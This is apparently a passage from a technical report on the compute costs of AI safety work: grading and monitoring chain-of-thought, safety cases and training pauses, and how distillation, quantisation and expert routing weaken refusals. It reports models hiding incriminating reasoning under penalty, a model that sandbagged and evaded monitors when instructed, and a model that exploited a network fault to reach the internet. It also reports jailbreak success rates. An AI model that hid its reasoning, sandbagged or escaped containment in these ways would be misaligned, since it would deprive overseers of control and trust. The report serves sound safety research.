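The rule slightly reduces the compute for grading. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, a grader that reads only the answer processes one-eleventh of the text. But the developer gives up a training signal. Once a monitor has read the chain of thought, adding its verdict to the reward takes almost no further compute, and the verdict may expose cheating that isn't visible in the answer.

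Without that signal, developers need tasks that are harder to cheat on and graders that can detect cheating from the model's output and actions. OpenAI's guidelines call for AI agents and human reviewers to find and repair faulty training tasks, which takes compute and staff time. OpenAI has not published how much of each this requires, or how many more training examples a model needs when graders can't see its reasoning.

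The developer also loses direct control over how the model reasons. Graders can't mark down an invalid argument that reaches the right answer, or discourage the model from mixing languages in its reasoning. Length penalties still affect the chain of thought, but a program can apply them without judging what the text means.

A developer can break the rule by accident, as OpenAI did when graders saw the chain of thought during some of the RL training for its recent models. OpenAI investigated and found no evidence that this had damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the investigation and mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's finding is compatible with Baker's result, because his team deliberately penalised incriminating reasoning, which probably put much more pressure on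 the model to hide it.

### Training for monitorability

Some researchers want to train the chain of thought directly, but for a different purpose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. This quantity measures how much easier the output is to predict for someone who has read the chain:

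mutual information = E[log p(output | prompt, chain) − log p(output | prompt)]

If an output has a probability of 0.3 given the prompt alone and 0.9 given both the prompt and the chain, it contributes log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 to the average.

The team tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved models without this damage and made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe behaviour.

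Unlike Baker's penalty, this objective does not reward a model for hiding a plan to cheat, because a chain that reveals the plan makes the output easier to predict. However, a chain that stated the answer without the reasons would also have high mutual information, so a developer would still need separate tests of whether the chain reveals misbehaviour.

The compute for such a stage depends on the training method. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, RL and on-policy self-distillation on models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. In that comparison, supervised fine-tuning runs for four passes through the data and the other two methods for only one, because they have to generate new answers and run a judge or teacher.

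The RL judge has 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token. For the 4-billion-parameter model, generating and training on a token takes 32 billion operations, and judging it takes another 20 billion. Supervised fine-tuning takes 24 billion operations per token, not counting the compute for writing the examples. The judge's share of the RL compute shrinks as the trained model grows, from 38 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model to 9 percent for the 24-billion-parameter model.

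### Monitoring a training run

A readable chain of thought is useful only if a person or program reads it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

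OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, although the figure varies widely between workloads. Having a second model of equal size read every token would add about 100 percent.

Monitoring takes a smaller share of total training compute. Generating a token takes 2P operations, and monitoring adds 20 percent of that, or 0.4P. Generation and the policy update together take 8P per token, so monitoring adds 5 percent to their compute. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, monitoring all of it would add about 0.5 percent of pretraining compute. As with other parts of RL, the overhead could be higher when measured in GPU-hours.

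For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring in all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. For that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the requirement to all inference with tools, including use by customers. The company says that monitoring customers' use takes significant compute but gives no figure. If the overhead is also near 20 percent, monitoring customers' use will eventually take more compute than monitoring training, because it recurs with every request.

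Monitors can make better use of compute when they have access to a model's reasoning. In its 2025 study, OpenAI gave monitors more time to reason about another model's behaviour. Their accuracy improved faster with access to that model's chain of thought than with only its actions and answers.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, especially when monitors could read the chain of thought for the follow-up answer and not just the answer. A developer can save these questions for suspicious cases. If 1 percent of answers receive a follow-up that adds 500 tokens to an original 5,000, inference compute rises by 0.1 percent, or by about 1.1 percent if the model has to process the original text again.

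### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra on September 3, reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary text.

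The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. Letting Astra write more may therefore not restore the monitorability lost between the two models.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Lower monitorability makes this figure harder to interpret, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The size of this effect depends on how much the flags relied on the chain of thought.

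The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design related to latent reasoning, but several of the safety experts it cited were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

Extra monitoring compute can make up for some of the loss if the evidence is in the chain of thought but hard to find. If the chain of thought leaves the evidence out, extra compute helps only if detectors can find it in the model's activations or actions. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

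### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. The company says this documentation should ideally become a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It considers this a long-term goal because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment.

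The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes the review process in an article by 卜淑情, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team documents how it will prevent misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor the run.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
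4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, can also trigger a pause if it undermines the safety case.

Writing and reviewing the documents takes mostly staff time, but collecting the evidence takes compute. The guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models work) and then fixing any weaknesses. Developers would have to repeat these tests as the model becomes more capable. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute the tests use.

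The guidelines also call for monitors with high recall, which usually raise more false alarms. If one false alarm stops 10,000 GPUs for an hour, the developer loses 10,000 GPU-hours, even though the monitor may have used very little compute.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases. The company also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Holding back a finished model adds no training compute, but it delays the return on the compute already used.

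### The cost of pausing

A pause adds no compute overhead measured in FLOP, because idle processors do no arithmetic. But it leaves GPU-hours unused and delays the run, and Leike counts the delay as part of the time-to-deployment tax. If 10,000 GPUs stand idle for two weeks, the developer loses 3.36 million GPU-hours, more than the 2.79 million that DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training. If the developer moves 90 percent of the GPUs to other work, only 336,000 GPU-hours go unused, but the paused run is still delayed by two weeks.

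Developers also lose something when they move GPUs to other work, and how much depends on how useful that work is compared with the delayed training. The loss may be small if the GPUs run safety tests that the developer would have needed anyway. A pause delays a release only if the release was waiting for the run to finish. If security work would take another two weeks anyway, pausing the run during that time may not change the release date.

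In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the newly secured systems, but many other workloads remained paused. It therefore moved some of its computing to other uses, though it has not disclosed how much hardware was idle. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

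OpenAI paused again in September after a model in training exploited a network fault to gain limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the incident happened on September 20, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2 and reports that training resumed on October 1, which fits an 11-day pause only if the incident happened on September 20.

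This pause probably left fewer useful ways to reassign the hardware, because it stopped evaluations as well as training, and much safety research on the most capable models requires running them. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access. OpenAI also built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so further interruptions are possible.

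An 11-day pause causes the same delay as a 20 percent slowdown over 55 days of training. Monitoring or better containment may therefore save more time than it takes if it prevents even one such pause. This comparison covers only time because OpenAI has not published how long the affected runs were or how much hardware they used.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments in August 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said this decision was independent of any safety incidents. Delaying a run before it starts may waste less hardware time than interrupting one, because the developer can schedule other work in advance.

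OpenAI says its pause weakened its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It has proposed common standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. To pass the first capability limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. If every leading developer stopped at the same limit, none would fall behind the others, but each would still have to find other uses for its hardware or leave it idle.

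## Distillation, low-precision weights and mixture-of-experts models

The reviews and monitoring described above apply to the model produced by training, but users often get a version that needs less compute to run. A developer can train a smaller model on the original's outputs (distillation) or store the original's weights with fewer bits (quantisation). Mixture-of-experts models save compute by running only part of the network for each token. Any of these methods can change how a model handles harmful requests while its scores on ordinary tasks barely change.

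### Why a distilled model may not refuse

In the simplest kind of distillation, a teacher model writes answers and a student model trains on them with the usual next-token loss. A 7-billion-parameter student needs about a tenth as much compute per token as a 70-billion-parameter teacher. To pass on reasoning ability, developers collect the teacher's solutions to problems in mathematics, science and coding and keep the correct ones. Hardly any of these problems call for a refusal, so the student sees almost no examples of one. A student that started from a base model may never have learned to refuse, and this training can weaken the habit in one that had, as other fine-tuning on harmless data does.

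*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They included several that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One attack added to each request some text that imitated the start of a model's reasoning. Under this attack, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 7.9 percent of the requests in the AdvBench test, and its distilled version did so for 58.6 percent. s1.1-32B showed a similar increase after its reasoning training.

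Li and colleagues' results vary, though they call the loss of safety systematic. On SORRY-Bench, a stronger version of the same attack succeeded 16.1 percent of the time against Qwen3-8B and 9.0 percent against its distilled version. Some of the students started from base models, so their poor results don't show that distillation removed any safety behavior.

The scoring also disadvantages reasoning models, because it counts a response as harmful if either the chain of thought or the final answer is harmful. Without an attack, four models that can answer with or without reasoning had an average harmful-response rate on SORRY-Bench of 16.3 percent with reasoning and 9.3 percent without. The rate with reasoning falls to 10.8 percent when only final answers are counted.

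Adding refusals to the distillation data takes very little compute. Suppose the data consist of 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Adding 10,000 refusals of 500 tokens each would increase the total by about 0.1 percent. Li and colleagues argue that developers should treat safety as an explicit objective during distillation. The harder problem is choosing a proportion of refusals that doesn't make the student refuse too much.

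### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
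3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favorite animal much more often after training, even though it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

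A simplified example shows why a shared origin helps. Suppose a model's output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Teacher and student have the same w₁, but the teacher's w₂, which represents its liking for cats, is larger by 1. A number prompt with the input (1, 0.5) mainly uses w₁, and the teacher's output for it is 0.5 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared difference raises the student's w₁ by 0.05 and its w₂ by 0.025. The student's w₂ has moved towards the teacher's, though the prompt had nothing to do with cats. If the two models had unrelated weights, most of the difference between their outputs would have other causes, and reducing it could move the student's w₂ towards the teacher's or away from it.

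Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the low-rank adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned every weight. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13 percent without a system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training.

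Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report a counterexample in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They passed a preference from teacher to student while training every weight of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students named the teacher's animal with higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

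| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but the effect was usually small without one. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's next-token probabilities. These contain more information than a sampled answer, and using them transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. A method that saves training steps can also copy unwanted traits faster.

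Choosing a teacher with a different origin reduces the risk without extra compute, if a suitable one exists. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by ignoring the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. But a student may need those tokens to learn the skills the developer wants. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes a narrower control based on how far the student moves in the direction of the teacher's trait. Filtering for suspicious words offers little protection, since number sequences contain none.

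### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation does not transfer all of a teacher model's knowledge to its student, which is useful when some of that knowledge is dangerous. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that distillation can make unlearning much harder to reverse through fine-tuning.

Researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs almost exactly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training the bilingual model to match the outputs had not removed all traces of Korean from its weights, whereas the new student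 had none to begin with.

Using a teacher that had gone through ordinary unlearning also produced resistant students. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO:

1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge with an existing unlearning method.
2. Make a copy and damage it by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy on the undamaged model's outputs until it recovers most of the wanted abilities.

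The formula for the damage is:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise

With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. A larger α leaves less of the original model, so the copy needs more training to recover and an attacker needs more training to restore the unwanted knowledge. In the Korean experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 gave some benefit. When the team removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, α had to reach about 0.55 before resistance improved much.

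At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and reportedly used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. However, Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and a distillation step also needs a forward pass through the teacher, so it takes 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. If the batches are the same size, UNDO uses 80 to 107 percent of the compute for retraining, and the saving may disappear. Even so, developers need to label only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

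If a developer was going to distil the model anyway, unlearning adds only a short fine-tuning run on the teacher.

Lee and colleagues got weaker results when they applied UNDO to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions of the WMDP benchmark. UNDO slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by 4.88 percent on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers attribute the weaker results to insufficient distillation, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but confirming it would take much more compute.

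### How rounding changes a model

Quantisation restricts each weight to a small set of values, 256 with 8 bits and 16 with 4 bits. Common methods divide the weights into groups and space the values according to the largest weight in each group. The next table shows a group of four weights rounded to values between −0.7 and 0.7. These values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and about 0.0055 apart at 8 bits.

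| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0.7 |
| Weight 2 | 0.31 | 0.3087 | 0.3 |
| Weight 3 | −0.12 | −0.1213 | −0.1 |
| Weight 4 | 0.04 | 0.0386 | 0.0 |
| Output for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.93 | 0.9260 | 0.9 |

The output is off by 0.03 at 4 bits and by 0.004 at 8 bits. Such errors occur throughout the network, and they can change whether a model refuses or complies when the two are almost equally likely.

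Quantising the weights saves memory and the time needed to move them, but the model still performs about as many operations. A 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from 14 GB at 16 bits per weight to about 3.9 GB at 4.5 bits, a typical size for 4-bit formats when you include the scaling information stored for each group of weights.

### Refusal at 8 and 4 bits

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that quantisation made two older chat models less safe. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat after quantisation by three methods that include fine-tuning. Before quantisation, the rate was 0.3 percent.

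| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |

Going from 8 to 4 bits made little difference, so much of the initial increase probably came from the fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned on harmless conversations, which can weaken refusals in other fine-tuning too. When the team instead used 10 harmful examples, the 4-bit rates rose to between 71 and 85 percent.

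Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which doesn't fine-tune the model. With sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals, the attack success rate was 25.1 percent for the original model, 39.1 percent at 8 bits and 42.4 percent at 4 bits. The rounding itself appears to have made the model less safe, even at 8 bits.

A more controlled study found no clear effect at 8 bits and effects in both directions at 4. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised versions on the same prompts:

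- 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent. It had not simply become safer, because it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.
- 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer after Kaya supplied its first eight tokens. An automatic judge put the rate at 24.2 percent, up from 18.0.
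- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

The 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the second kind of test, but these changes roughly cancelled out. Comparing individual answers can therefore suggest a loss of safety even when the overall rate has barely changed.

To find the cause, Kaya added other errors of the same size to the original weights. Random errors had little effect on average, while reversing the real rounding errors tended to reverse the change in behaviour. The pattern of errors therefore determined the direction of the change. Even half of Llama's rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so a developer who checks only general quality would miss the drop.

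The pattern also depends on the software. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, changed neither model significantly. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar in which this format never changed refusal rates by more than 3 points, while other methods changed them by up to 57. Testing each version against its original takes little compute. For a 3-billion-parameter model, generating two 128-token answers to each of 400 prompts takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, not counting the compute used to judge them.

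### Restoring safety after quantisation

Q-resafe, the method of Chen and colleagues, repairs a quantised model with DPO. The original and quantised models answer the same prompts, and DPO trains the quantised model to prefer the original's answers, so no human has to rank them. To limit side effects, Q-resafe updates only the weights that matter most for safety. It scores each weight's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss and ignoring the sign.

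The share of weights updated determines the balance between time and safety for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Updating 60 percent of the weights gives nearly all the benefit. In a separate comparison, Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours, while ordinary DPO reached similar safety in 9.6 on a model quantised with LLM-QAT and 3.8 on one quantised with QLoRA. Updating fewer weights explains only part of this gap, since updating all of them took 2.1 hours. Adapter size doesn't explain the rest, because at the rank of 2,048 that Chen and colleagues used, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has as many trained weights as the matrix itself.

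The repair works less well at very low precision. At 2 bits, attacks on the repaired model still succeeded 12.4 percent of the time.

A developer can also skip the training and keep the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues tried this with the sampling settings that had raised AWQ's rate to 42.4 percent, and the rate fell to 25.0 percent, the same as the original model's. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) takes a similar approach. Protecting more weights uses more memory. Keeping 5 percent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 gives an average of 4.6 bits per weight, but keeping 60 percent at 16 bits gives 11.2, which loses most of the memory savings.

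### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A gating network gives every expert a weight for each token, and only the experts with the highest weights run. If four experts get weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the layer uses two, its output is:

output = 0.5 × expert₁(x) + 0.3 × expert₂(x)

The model doesn't run the other two experts for that token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, and about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. A forward pass takes about a ninth of the compute of a dense model the same size, although all the experts still have to be in memory.

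Specialisation could make safety more fragile if refusal depends on a few experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which harmful requests consistently activated certain experts, and the models became much less safe when those experts were inactive. Fine-tuning can accidentally have a similar effect by changing which experts the gating networks send harmful requests to.

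A mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself make a model unsafe. The three safest models in the comparison by Li and colleagues all use it. But their developers also used different safety data and training methods, and the dense Gemma-3-27B did better than several larger mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about how the architecture affects safety.

### Keeping the routing stable

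Kim and colleagues measure the change in routing with the KL divergence between the gating weights before and after fine-tuning. If the weights for three experts go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the divergence is:

0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.58

In three models, this drift grew during fine-tuning, even on harmless data, and harmful answers increased with it. This correlation is weak evidence that the drift causes harmful answers, since both could rise with any long training run. The SafeMoE method provides a better test because it penalises the drift directly.

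SafeMoE first records how the safety-trained model routes 100 harmful instructions. During fine-tuning, it occasionally inserts steps that pull the routing of these instructions back to the recorded weights. The table gives the share of harmful answers before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with SafeMoE. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite trained on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples, and the other models only on 500 harmful examples.

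| Model | Active parameters | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1.3 billion | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.4 billion | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 39 billion | 7% | 78% | 8% |

These results support the claim that routing matters. Mixing safe examples into the data, a defence that does not account for routing, still left DeepSeek-V2-Lite giving harmful answers 25 percent of the time. SafeMoE was weaker in one case, where OLMoE was trained to write database queries and still gave harmful answers to 17 percent of the requests.

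SafeMoE adds about 2 percent to training time, close to what one pass over 100 short instructions would add to training on 5,500 examples. This figure excludes the time spent tuning the strength of the penalty, which Kim and colleagues did separately for each model. Like other limits on fine-tuning, SafeMoE is mainly useful to a company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers.

### Application to frontier systems

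The routing results are the most likely to apply to frontier systems, because they cover several architectures and models with up to 141 billion total parameters, and the effect was as large in the biggest models as in the smallest. But DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest model tested, and nobody has shown that its refusals depend on a few experts.

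Kaya's quantisation results for one small model don't apply even to other small models, or to other 4-bit versions of the same model. Kaya also didn't test models trained to tolerate low precision, which companies may use. Large developers can still use Kaya's method of comparing each quantised model with its original on the same prompts.

Subliminal learning is harder to judge. It isn't limited to small models, since it also appeared in GPT-4.1. However, OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so researchers can't tell whether low-rank adapters caused the effect there. Most of the later experiments also measured harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a tendency to deceive might be passed on more or less easily than these preferences.

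UNDO's strongest setting takes nearly as much compute as another pretraining run, which few developers would accept for a frontier model. Using it on smaller models distilled from the frontier model is more realistic.

Developers can also combine these techniques, and the effects may not simply add up. Rounding can slightly change the gating weights, which is enough to send a token to a different expert if two are almost tied. Kim and colleagues found that SafeMoE worked on 4-bit versions of Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral. They reported no results for the unquantised versions, so their results can't show whether rounding had already moved harmful requests to other experts.
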